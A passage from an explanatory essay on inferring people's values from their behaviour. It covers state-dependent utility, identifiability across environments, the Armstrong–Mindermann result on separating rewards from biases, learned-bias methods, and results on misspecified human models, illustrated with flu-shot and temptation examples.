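Economists have long worried about the same thing. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when policies change. A model that captures only the old rules can't predict what people will do under a new policy.

### Beliefs and desires that trade off

In these examples, the observer knows what Miriam believes about her risk. If the observer has to infer her beliefs too, her choices leave even more undetermined. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and would lose 4 points by getting wet. Beth thinks the chance is 80% and would lose 2.5 points. Both expect to lose 2 points if they leave their umbrellas at home, so both will take one whenever they would lose less than 2 points by carrying it. An observer therefore can't tell the two women apart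 from these choices, however many are recorded.

Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the general form of the problem. Let μ(*s*) be a person's probability for state *s* and *u*ₛ her utility function in that state. Now take any other belief μ̃ that gives every state some probability, and rescale her utilities to compensate:

$$\tilde{u}_s=\frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde{\mu}(s)}\,u_s$$

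The probability of each state multiplied by the utility in it is unchanged, so every option has the same expected utility as before. Ann and Beth are an example, since 0.5 × 4 and 0.8 × 2.5 both equal 2.

New information can sometimes separate the two. If both women look outside and see that it is pouring, Ann will take an umbrella if the burden of carrying it is at most 4 points, and Beth only if it is at most 2.5. A side bet can also work. Ann should pay up to 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and Beth up to 80p.

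Both tests assume that the stakes matter equally whether or not it rains. Suppose that Ann would take a taxi home in the rain, and so values each extra pound four times as much when it rains. She will then pay up to 80p for the ticket, like Beth, although she still thinks the chance of rain is 50%.

Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes a political expert who believes a certain candidate will win. She thinks his victory would be such a disaster that she would no longer care about money. She therefore has no reason to bet on him, and an onlooker who inferred her beliefs from her bets would conclude that she expects him to lose.

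Sometimes an observer can detect the problem from the bets alone. Baccelli describes a Mr Smith, whose wife faces a dangerous operation and who would become more cautious about money if she died. For a prize of 100, he would rather bet on an event with a 10% chance in which she lives than on one with a 50% chance in which she dies. For a prize of 9, he prefers the opposite. An observer who assumes he bets on whichever event he thinks more likely can see that no single set of beliefs explains both choices. But if his wife's death simply halved the value of every pound to him, his bets would be consistent and the observer would still infer the wrong beliefs.

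The game theorist Robert Aumann raised the problem with Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory derives a person's beliefs from her choices between bets. Savage admitted it was serious, but wrote that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along."

Tsakas proposes a way round this problem. In one example, a woman's husband is paralysed, and an observer wants to know how likely she thinks he is to recover. Her bets on his recovery are unreliable because money may be worth more to her if he recovers and they can spend it together. However, he is in a trial that gives him an equal chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, it should make no difference to her which one he took. The observer can therefore trust her bets on which one he took, as long as some of them count only if he recovers and others only if he doesn't.

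Suppose these bets show that she thinks there is a 60% probability that he had the drug if he recovers, and 30% if he doesn't. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these figures must average to the trial's 50%, so she must think he has a two-thirds chance of recovery overall. By Bayes' rule, she then gives him a 53% chance of recovery if he took the placebo, which is her estimate of his chances without the drug.

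As Tsakas acknowledges, the method replaces one assumption with another that is easier to defend. For example, the drug must have no side effects that would matter to her. Baccelli had argued that any complete solution needs evidence of preferences that go beyond choices, such as what people would prefer if the probabilities were different. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, rejects the view, held by many economists, that the problem is solvable only when the person can influence the event in question. An AI system that only watches Ann and Beth leave the house can't set up such bets, and would have to assume something about how much they mind getting wet.

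### What a change of environment can settle

Observing someone in a different environment resolves many of these ambiguities. The immunity test separates fear of flu from a liking for vaccination because only the fear depends on the risk. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square *x* and sometimes passes through *y* on the way. The agent may care only about *x*, or may also like *y* a little. Adding walls can show which is true. In one of their mazes, the agent prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4 steps away.

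An experimenter with complete control over what each action leads to could measure the whole reward function. Choices between pairs of states would reveal the best and worst ones. For every other state, the experimenter would offer the agent either that state for certain or a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent was indifferent. Suppose Miriam's scale runs from 0 for flu to 1 for a healthy winter. If she is indifferent between a sore arm and a gamble with a 98% chance of the healthy winter and a 2% chance of flu, the sore arm scores 0.98. With *d* states and a permitted error of ε, the number of experiments grows only in proportion to log(*d*/ε), because each experiment can halve the range of possible scores for many states at once.

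Real observers have much less control. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only add and remove walls in a 10-by-10 maze, where the rewards ran from 0 to 10. The best method that used a single maze misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 points on average. They did better with several mazes, choosing each new one to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

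A perfectly rational agent's choices don't reveal the unit or zero point of its reward function, however the environment is changed. Its choices stay the same if every reward is multiplied by the same positive number, or if the same number is added to the reward in every state. Amin and Singh compare this to measuring rewards in dollars or cents. This doesn't matter when predicting one person's choices, but a system that had to weigh Miriam's wants against her partner's would need a common unit.

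If the person's choices are noisy in a known way, their behaviour also determines the unit of reward. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount rates, determines the reward function up to an added constant. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the environments are not different enough to identify the reward if one potential in the first and another in the second would produce the same shaped reward.

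This result is consistent with the earlier one, that potential shaping is undetectable whatever a person's actions lead to, because the two differ in what the reward can depend on. Amin and Singh attach rewards to states, and Cao and colleagues attach them to states and actions. Shaping usually makes the reward for a step depend on where the step leads. In a single environment, averaging over the possible next states removes this dependence, but the average changes when the transition probabilities do, so the shaping can be detected. If the reward can depend on the next state, shaping remains undetectable however the transition probabilities change. So part of the ambiguity is removed by an assumption about the form of the reward function, not by anything the person did.

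These theorems also require the person to want the same things in both environments, but Miriam might become more afraid of flu from one October to the next. An observer could instead watch two people in different circumstances, as in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), but then both must share one reward function. If the environments differ only slightly, small errors in measuring the behaviour can become large errors in the inferred reward. Cao and colleagues show that a deadline can sometimes replace a second environment, because people's choices change as the deadline approaches.

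Changing the environment is also less useful for telling beliefs from desires, because people respond to the change they believe has happened. If Miriam ignores her immunity test and gets the shot anyway, she may like being vaccinated, or she may not trust the test.

### Why reasons are harder to pin down than rewards

The properties that someone values raise the same problem. Suppose that in Schwarz's example of the coloured cups, you prefer the coffee in the red cup to the tea in the blue one by 3 points. The taste may account for all 3 points, or the colour may. Or you may prefer the coffee's taste by 5 points and the blue cup by 2. If the host swaps the cups, your preference for the coffee stays at 3 points in the first case, becomes a preference of 3 points for the tea in the second, and rises to 7 in the third. One swap therefore separates taste from colour, but it doesn't separate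 taste from caffeine or any other property that the coffee keeps in either cup.

Some reasons may occur together in every environment the observer will see. Suppose Miriam would lose 100 points by catching flu, 70 for the fever and 30 for missed work, while her sister would lose 30 for the fever and 70 for missed work. As long as flu always brings both, the sisters have the same reward function. If they also share beliefs, they will make the same choices about the shot, the pill and everything else that affects their risk.

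In these models, a rational person's behaviour follows from her reward function and her beliefs, and many sets of reasons can lead to the same reward function. If two sets of reasons give the same reward function and the same beliefs, they produce the same behaviour in every environment. Behaviour can therefore never determine her reasons more precisely than it determines her rewards. Skalse and colleagues state the general principle that anything computed from an ambiguous intermediate result inherits its ambiguity.

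The sisters may start to choose differently if their employers introduce sick pay. A reward learner can record this difference as well as a learner that represents reasons, provided it lists flu with sick pay and flu without it as separate states. The learner that represents reasons also assumes that fever is equally bad in both states. This lets it predict how Miriam would respond to another illness that causes fever, which a reward learner with a separate number for each illness couldn't do. The prediction will be wrong if she minds fever only when she has flu.

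Any advantage of inferring reasons must therefore come from better priors, more varied environments or other kinds of evidence, rather than from extracting more information from the same choices. A reward learner could also use the more varied environments.

Priors matter because when two explanations predict the same choices, observing those choices doesn't change how likely each one is relative to the other. Suppose an observer starts out 95% sure that Miriam gets the shot to avoid flu, with a 5% chance that she simply likes being vaccinated. After a hundred Octobers of watching her choose, the observer is still 95% sure. If Miriam then learns that she is immune, this observer, with β at 1, expects her to get the shot anyway with a probability of 16%. An observer who started with the opposite priors would put it at 93%. The 16% is probably closer to the truth, because few people enjoy vaccination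 for its own sake. But the observer knows this from experience of other people, and would misjudge Miriam if she were an exception.

Other evidence helps when it settles something that choices leave open. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources of data with complementary ambiguities together always leave less undetermined than either does alone, though they find that most sources have similar ambiguities in a fixed environment. One of the most informative sources is a large set of noisy comparisons between short episodes, including comparisons with nothing happening. In principle, these would fix the reward for every possible step in Miriam's world. They would show exactly how much she minds catching flu, but not how much of that is due to the fever and how much to the missed work.

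## Can a learner separate a person's values from their errors?

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even when an observer knows exactly how a person makes decisions, the person's choices determine their rewards only up to potential shaping. Real observers don't know this much. People procrastinate, forget and misjudge risks, so anyone who learns their values from their behaviour has to decide which of their actions were mistakes.

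Suppose Miriam books a flu shot every October when the clinic sends her a reminder, then stays home on the morning of the appointment. She may want the shot but keep putting it off, in which case she might be glad of a lift to the clinic. Or she may not want it, and book only because she finds it awkward to ignore the clinic.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem in its general form. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, the process that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes her skill, her biases, her forgetfulness and her false beliefs. Together the two produce her policy π, a complete list of what she would do in every situation:

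$$p(R)=\pi$$

Nobody can observe the planner or the reward function directly. To give the learner the best possible chance, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it already knows the person's whole policy, so watching her further would teach it nothing new.

Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy. The proof starts with any reward function, such as one in which Miriam loves having flu, and pairs it with a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs what Miriam does. Together they predict her behaviour perfectly. The same planner would work with any other reward function, so her behaviour rules none of them out.

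Miriam's missed appointments show what such explanations look like. In the earlier example, the trip and the needle take away 2 points and the protection adds 5.4. Suppose she triples the weight of any effort she has to make the same day. When the reminder comes, the trip is still some days off, so the shot seems worth 3.4 points overall and she books it. On the day of the appointment, the effort feels like 6 points, more than the 5.4 she would gain, so she stays at home. The first row of the table gives this explanation. The other three rows give degenerate explanations, which Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct for any policy.

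| How she chooses | Reward for booking | For ignoring the reminder | For going | For staying at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the best total, but triples today's effort | 0 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Indifferent planner: books, then stays at home, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy planner: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy planner: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

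All four explanations predict the same behaviour, but an assistant trying to maximise Miriam's rewards would treat her differently under each. Under the first, it would get her to the clinic. Under the indifferent planner, it would have no reason to do anything. Under the greedy planner, it would help her keep booking and missing appointments, and under the anti-greedy planner, it would try to prevent whatever she was about to do.

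The possible harm is large. Regret is how far a course of action falls short of the best one, measured by the person's true rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an assistant does, its regret under some reward function will be at least half the worst possible. Since every reward function fits the behaviour, the assistant can't rule out that this is the person's true one.

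The greedy and anti-greedy planners are one case of a general symmetry. Someone who perfectly maximises *R* behaves the same as someone who perfectly minimises −*R*, because the option with the highest score under *R* has the lowest score under −*R*. Suppose Miriam no longer procrastinates, and going is worth 3.4 points to her while staying at home is worth 0. For a woman with the opposite rewards, going would be worth −3.4. If she always picked what was worst for her, she would go too. If both women learned that they were immune, going would be worth −2 to Miriam and 2 to her opposite, and both would stay at home.

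Any change in the environment affects both women's choices in the same way, so the experiments that separate one rational person's possible rewards from another's can't tell these two women apart. Random errors don't help either, because the Boltzmann formula depends only on β multiplied by the utility, and this product stays the same if both change sign.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether it would help separate a person's values from their errors. They measure how simple an explanation is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

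Take the simplest planner and reward function that fit Miriam's behaviour, and suppose their program is *L* bits long. Running the planner on the reward function gives her policy. A little more code then turns the policy into a degenerate explanation, such as "ignore the rewards and do this" or "score 1 for doing this and pick the highest score". If the extra code takes at most *c* bits, then:

$$K(\text{degenerate explanation})\le L+c$$

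Therefore, no explanation of her behaviour can be more than *c* bits simpler than the degenerate ones. A similar argument applies to opposite rewards. The code that reverses the signs of a planner and a reward function is short, and running it twice restores the original, so the true explanation and its opposite differ in length by at most *c* bits.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results, but only for a "reasonable" programming language, one in which *c* is small. In a language that wrote the true explanation as the single symbol 0, that explanation would easily be the simplest. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, though any ordinary language needs very little code to reverse a sign or find the highest score in a list.

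A few bits can still matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. A learner could use Occam's razor to reject the opposite rewards if their program were always longer. But their program might be shorter in a language whose basic command finds the lowest score rather than the highest, and an assistant's view of whether Miriam likes flu shouldn't depend on the choice of programming language.

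Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. A learner could penalise explanations that take a long time to run, but the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself, and so do the greedy planners if they can read the reward function's program as well as its output. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but it would still allow mixtures, such as a planner that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

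In the last step of the argument, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove that the sensible explanation people would accept is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Their first reason is that it contains far more information. It has to specify how large each bias is in each situation, and to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The degenerate explanations imply either no regret or the same regret at every step. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and that centuries of work have produced no simple method for separating values from errors.

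These reasons are not conclusive, because a short program can produce an explanation that contains a lot of information. Suppose Miriam really does count today's effort as triple, and the learner knows what she would do for thousands of combinations of distance, price and risk. The shortest program that produces all these choices might store her values and her bias, then calculate the choices from them. The indifferent planner must produce the same choices, so it would need the same calculation plus an instruction to ignore the rewards. The sensible explanation would then be among the simplest.

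That depends on Miriam's behaviour coming from a well-defined set of values and a separate set of biases. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubts that people are like this. He describes human decisions as the product of many interacting processes that evolved because they helped people to reproduce. He thinks that if the brain optimises anything, it is probably reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their values.

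In Christiano's "easy" problem, the learner has unlimited computing power and a full table of what a person would do. He still considers the problem wide open, because accuracy, the usual standard for a model, doesn't help. A perfectly accurate model of Miriam predicts that she will miss her appointment, but to do better than she does, an assistant must also identify missing it as a mistake.

### Why asking does not escape the theorem

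The theorem still applies if we ask Miriam why she stayed at home, because her answer is also behaviour and therefore part of her policy. Suppose she says that she wanted to go but couldn't face it. Most people would accept this as good evidence that she wants the shot, but the indifferent planner would also book the shot, stay at home and say that it wanted to go.

A learner could interpret everything people say as actions that perfectly rational agents take for their effects. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) compares this to how a sensible listener hears a dishonest politician's speech, without taking it literally. Armstrong argues that adding psychology papers, novels and the behaviour of every other human being to the learner's data wouldn't rule out this interpretation.

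The learner can treat Miriam's answer as evidence of her reasons only if it assumes that she is sincere and that she knows why she stayed at home. Both assumptions will often be reasonable, but her behaviour can't establish them. If she adds that she is always honest with the clinic, the learner has to assume that this statement is sincere too.

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and decides to call his bet. Judging by the cards, she will almost certainly win, but Bob has been betting as if he had the one hand that beats hers. She may want the money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. These motives are opposites in this hand, yet they lead to the same action. Looking inside Alice's head would provide another kind of evidence.

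If Alice were a computer program, we might be able to tell from her code whether she estimated her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called when that chance was high or low. But this works only if the parts of the program labelled "cards" and "chance of winning" represent those things, and the parts of a human brain have no such labels.

### The assumptions people share

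Armstrong doesn't regard the theorem as grounds for general scepticism, because people constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree. He and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't get from observation. These assumptions specify which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, so Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions.

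Such an assumption can be very simple but still leave many explanations possible. Assuming that people try to get what they want rules out the anti-greedy planner but not the greedy planner, under which Miriam is perfectly rational because her only reward is for doing what she does anyway. The learner would also need to assume something about rewards, for instance that people mostly care about outcomes such as flu.

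Shared assumptions may also be wrong, or less widely shared than they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued with them.

Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic case for how an AI system could learn this distinction. In the optimistic case, programmers label a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases, and the system learns from them roughly what a preference is. It can then understand everything people have written on the subject. In the pessimistic case, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate, and the system goes wrong on the first case unlike those examples. For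 example, Armstrong thinks that letting an irrelevant number affect how much one will pay is formally very close to having a taste. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the system would lack the right labels.

Sammy Martin, replying to Armstrong, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Miriam stays at home, but she might approve of an assistant that arranged a lift. If her preferences are the same in both cases, the difference must come from her biases. This comparison could reduce the number of labels the system needs, but it assumes that approving and acting express the same preferences.

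### Errors as savings of effort

Tan and colleagues propose a more systematic assumption, resource rationality, which treats apparent errors as the result of using limited time, memory and attention sensibly. Habits reduce the need for planning, for example, and judging a risk from the few cases that come to mind takes less work than estimating it properly. A learner could build this in as a prior that favours planners with realistic limits. The learner would also give more weight to decisions a person had thought about for longer.

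Tan and colleagues say that this prior, unlike a simplicity prior, may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise, but they don't prove it. The prior counts against the anti-greedy planner, since it makes little sense to use scarce attention to find the worst option. The greedy planner fits the prior well, because it needs almost no thought and never makes a mistake. Resource rationality limits only the planner, so the learner still needs some limit on the rewards. Tan and colleagues note that without such limits, a utility function could give a high score to whatever the person did.

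The assumption can also make a learner underestimate what someone wants. Suppose Miriam forgets half of her appointments. She could prevent this by setting an alarm, but the effort would take away half a point. If the shot is worth 3.4 points to her, the alarm gains her 1.7, so she should set it. When she doesn't, a learner that assumes she uses her effort well will conclude that the shot is worth less than 1 point to her, even though she may have just overestimated her memory.

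Researchers could reply that trusting one's memory was efficient in the conditions in which people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann think working this out in practice would be extremely difficult. They also object that the reply assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

### Learning the errors from examples

A learner could try to infer from data what errors people make, instead of assuming them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. But she could also have missed the deadline because she overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later, and a model that allows only random errors can't distinguish these explanations.

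Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This rules out planners that behave arbitrarily from one task to the next, but someone who always minimises −*R* is also consistent, so Shah and colleagues add a further assumption, which has two versions. In the first version, the learner knows the person's rewards in some tasks, studies her errors there, and uses them to infer her rewards in other tasks. In the second, the learner assumes that she is close to optimal. It starts with a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

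They tested both versions on 12 simulated agents that moved around small grids with rewards on seven of the squares. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half of the agents also made random errors. The score was the share of the possible reward that a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards. For the optimal agent, the last column gives the share of its moves that the learner predicted correctly after the walls changed.

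| Learner | Average score, all 12 agents | Score, optimal agent | Moves predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the agent is optimal | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Learns errors from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Learns errors and rewards, starting near optimal | 86% | 89% | 64% |
| Learns errors and rewards, with no such start | 3% | 3% | 72% |
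| Uses an exact planner, made for an optimal agent | 72% | 98% | 26% |

Both ways of learning the errors did better on average than assuming the wrong kind of error. Without the optimal starting point, the learner recovered almost nothing of value, as expected from the theorem. Yet this learner predicted the optimal agent's moves best, while the exact planner predicted them worst but recovered the rewards almost perfectly. This is partly because several moves are often equally good, which makes prediction a poor test here. Even so, the results support Christiano's point that accurate prediction doesn't show whether a learner has separated values from errors.

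Learners that adapted to errors had to use a neural network that plans only approximately, and Shah and colleagues judged that this lost more than the adaptation gained. Their judgment holds for the optimal agent, where the exact planner scored 98%, but not for the average across agents, because the exact planner scored only 9% on some of those that made random errors.

The method is harder to apply to people. Shah and colleagues point out that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so Miriam's habits with paperwork may reveal little about how she deals with needles. Someone also has to supply the known rewards. A programmer who tells the system that Miriam wants to pay her bills on time, so that it can learn how she procrastinates, is also making a normative assumption.

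### People who are still learning

Some errors disappear with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out what she likes, for example a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. An observer sees her choices but not how much she enjoyed each film. What the observer can learn about her preferences depends on how her choices improve.

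The weaker of the two assumptions is that the viewer has "no regret", meaning that her average shortfall per choice shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then always guess that her latest choice is her favourite. If enjoyment is measured from 0 to 1, the total loss from acting on these guesses exceeds the viewer's total shortfall by at most 1 point.

The observer can't learn how much she likes anything else, just as with a perfectly rational person. A viewer who always picks thrillers may like only thrillers or like every kind of film equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any guess will be wrong about one of these viewers by an amount that never shrinks.

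Their other assumption is that the viewer follows the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of her own enjoyment that get closer to the truth. Her less frequent choices then show how much she likes the alternatives. If *N*(*a*) is the number of times she has chosen *a*, the observer estimates:

$$R(a)-R(b)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{N(a)}{N(b)}$$

If the viewer has watched 73 thrillers and 27 comedies, and β is 1, she prefers thrillers by about 1 point. Her early mistakes still count, but they matter less as she watches more films. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero if the viewer learns quickly enough. The guarantee applies only once she has tried every option, and it is weak for options she rarely chooses. When her choices also affect what she can do later, the observer learns the long-run value of each action rather than the reward, so it still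 cannot detect shaping.

These results are consistent with the theorem because the observer knows what kind of planner the viewer has. The formula requires a known β that isn't negative. If β were −1, the same 73 thrillers would mean she prefers comedies by a point. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that their Boltzmann learner doesn't have realistic human limits, since it must eventually estimate every value perfectly.

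Both assumptions fail for mistakes that people never stop making. If Miriam wants the shot but misses her appointment every October, her average shortfall doesn't shrink. An observer who assumes she is learning from experience will conclude that she prefers to stay at home, and each missed appointment will seem to confirm it.

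## How much does a wrong model of human limits distort the result?

A model is misspecified if its assumptions about what causes behaviour are false. An observer's model of Miriam is misspecified if it assumes that she is learning from her missed appointments, or that they are all random slips. Skalse and Abate expect that no model of human behaviour will be completely free of such errors, except perhaps in very narrow settings. The practical questions are how far an error in the model distorts the inferred values, and whether a more detailed model of people's limits gets closer to the truth.

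### Temptation and false beliefs

People's mistakes often follow a pattern. If someone smokes every day but wishes he could quit, a model that allows only random errors will infer from his repeated choice that he wants to smoke. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that allows for false beliefs and for plans that people later abandon.

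One explanation for abandoned plans is hyperbolic discounting, which divides a future reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* is how strongly the person favours the present. If *k* is 1 and delays are in days, she prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her today. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because they are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 to her today. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. She would never switch under ordinary discounting, which shrinks a reward by the same proportion for each day of delay.

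Evans and colleagues apply this to a walker looking for a meal in a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Each meal has an immediate and a delayed reward. Suppose a doughnut gives the walker 6 points at once and takes away 4 a step later, while the café gives him 1 point at once and 6 a step later. He starts three steps from a doughnut shop, and the café is two steps beyond it.

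| | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Total without discounting | 2 | 7 |
| How it seems from the start | 0.70 | 1.02 |
| How it seems at the doughnut shop | 4.00 | 1.83 |

A "naive" walker sets out for the café and ends up eating a doughnut. A "sophisticated" walker foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Both score an action *a* in state *s* by the same formula:

$$EU_{s,d}[a]=\frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

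The naive and sophisticated walkers differ in the next action, *a′*, that they expect to take. The naive walker assumes that he will still see the options as he does today, while the sophisticated walker knows that a doughnut will look better once it is in front of him.

The observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the walker's utilities, beliefs, discounting and random errors together. If the walker heads for the café but stops for a doughnut, he probably prefers the café, though not by much, or he would have resisted. If the noodle shop is closed, he may instead have taken the longer route because he wanted noodles, then settled for the café when he found the shop shut.

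In one test, the walker eats doughnuts in two of three episodes and takes the long way to the café in the other. The model gives a 59% probability that he prefers the café. If it didn't account for temptation, it would infer that he prefers doughnuts and treat the café trip as noise. When Evans and colleagues showed the same episodes to 50 people, 54% thought he preferred the café.

They also asked 120 people to rate explanations of a single walk. These participants knew that the walker was well informed and had seen him choose the café before, and they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Another 71 people without this background wrote explanations in their own words, and they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked temptation below the other two.

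Both 59% and 54% are close to even odds, and the 54% has a margin of error of 7 points. Allowing for temptation mainly stopped the observer from drawing a confident conclusion about doughnuts. The walker is also fictional, and Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

### Why more data can make the answer worse

A misspecified model can become more confident in the wrong answer as it gets more data. Suppose, as before, that the flu shot's protection is worth 5.4 points to Miriam and the effort of the trip takes away 2, but she triples the weight of any effort she has to make the same day. On the morning of an appointment, going seems 0.6 points worse than staying at home, so with β at 1, she goes 35% of the time.

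A learner that doesn't know about this bias predicts that she will keep 97% of her appointments if the protection is worth 5.4 points to her, which is the right figure, and 35% if it is worth 1.4. Each appointment she misses therefore favours the wrong figure by 20 to 1, while each one she keeps favours the right figure by less than 3 to 1. If she misses six appointments out of ten, the odds in favour of the wrong figure are more than a million to one, and the learner is more misled than if it had seen none of the appointments.

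Her bookings are evidence that the learner's model is wrong. She books a few days ahead, when the trip has its normal weight, so she books 97% of the time. In a model without the bias, no single value explains both how often she books and how often she goes. If the learner sees equal numbers of bookings and mornings, its best fit is a value of about 2.7 points, half the true one. Anyone who compared the predicted frequencies with the real ones would notice the poor fit, but it would not show up in a program that outputs only the best-fitting reward.

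Even that check can fail to reveal the problem when people follow long-term plans. Suppose a student revises every evening for three months to pass an exam. A model that assumes she simply enjoys revising predicts her evenings perfectly until the exam is over. A model that correctly includes her ambition, but slightly overestimates how often she takes an evening off, could score worse on most of the data.

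### Which errors a learner can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* which errors in the model do no harm when the learner has unlimited data. They use two standards of success. The inferred reward function meets the lenient standard if it has the same optimal courses of action as the true reward function, and the strict standard if it also ranks every other course of action correctly.

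| The learner's assumption | Errors it tolerates under the lenient standard | Errors it tolerates under the strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| The person always chooses optimally | None | Fails even if the assumption is true |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes | Only a wrong β |

Suppose Miriam multiplied same-day effort by 2.5 instead of 3. Going to the clinic would then seem 0.4 points better to her than staying at home, and she would go 60% of the time. A Boltzmann learner would correctly infer that going is best, but would estimate the advantage at 0.4 points instead of 3.4. An assistant that relied on this estimate might cancel the shot for something worth half a point to her. With effort tripled, she usually stays at home, and the learner fails the lenient standard too.

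Under either assumption, getting the discount or the transition probabilities wrong distorts the result. Suppose the learner correctly infers that going to the clinic is better by 3.4 points and knows that the trip loses her 2. If it thinks her discount is 0.5 when it is really 0.9, it will infer that the protection is worth 10.8 points next period instead of 6. An assistant that combined this figure with the correct discount would send her even if the trip lost her 6 points, which is more than the 5.4 the protection is worth to her today. Skalse and Abate point out that researchers usually choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily.

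These results are strict because they require the learner to get the optimal behaviour exactly right for every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount to give nearly correct results, but they don't analyse that case in the 2023 paper. A learner restricted to reward functions of a simple form may also tolerate more error.

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. If the clinic had run out of the painless spray, a learner that treated it as available would infer that Miriam prefers needles. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that such errors can be catastrophic.

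### How quickly the error grows

Some error in the model is inevitable, and even a small one can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, then give conditions under which small errors in the model lead only to small errors in the reward. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model predicts exactly the right probabilities and grows as the predictions get worse.

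The worst case that Hong and colleagues consider involves choices on a continuous scale. Suppose someone can set a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and a learner sees her set it to 0.9 and concludes that she likes high settings. But people who like low settings have a rare habit of turning the dial to almost exactly 0.9. The learner's model leaves out this habit and is still nearly perfect, because the omission hardly affects its predictions overall. Yet the one setting it saw is much better evidence of liking low settings than high ones. Hong and colleagues prove that, for any set of observations of this kind, some such habit would make the squared error in the inferred reward more than half the largest possible. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the habit has to coincide exactly with the data.

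The better-behaved case requires the person's choices to respond to rewards in a consistent way. Roughly, if she already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make her choose vanilla. The formal condition is called strong log-concavity. When it holds for both the person and the model, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model:

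$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\le\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here θ\* are the true reward parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones, while π\* is the person's behaviour and π̃ is the behaviour the model predicts. The guarantee is weak when different rewards lead to similar behaviour, because *c* is then small.

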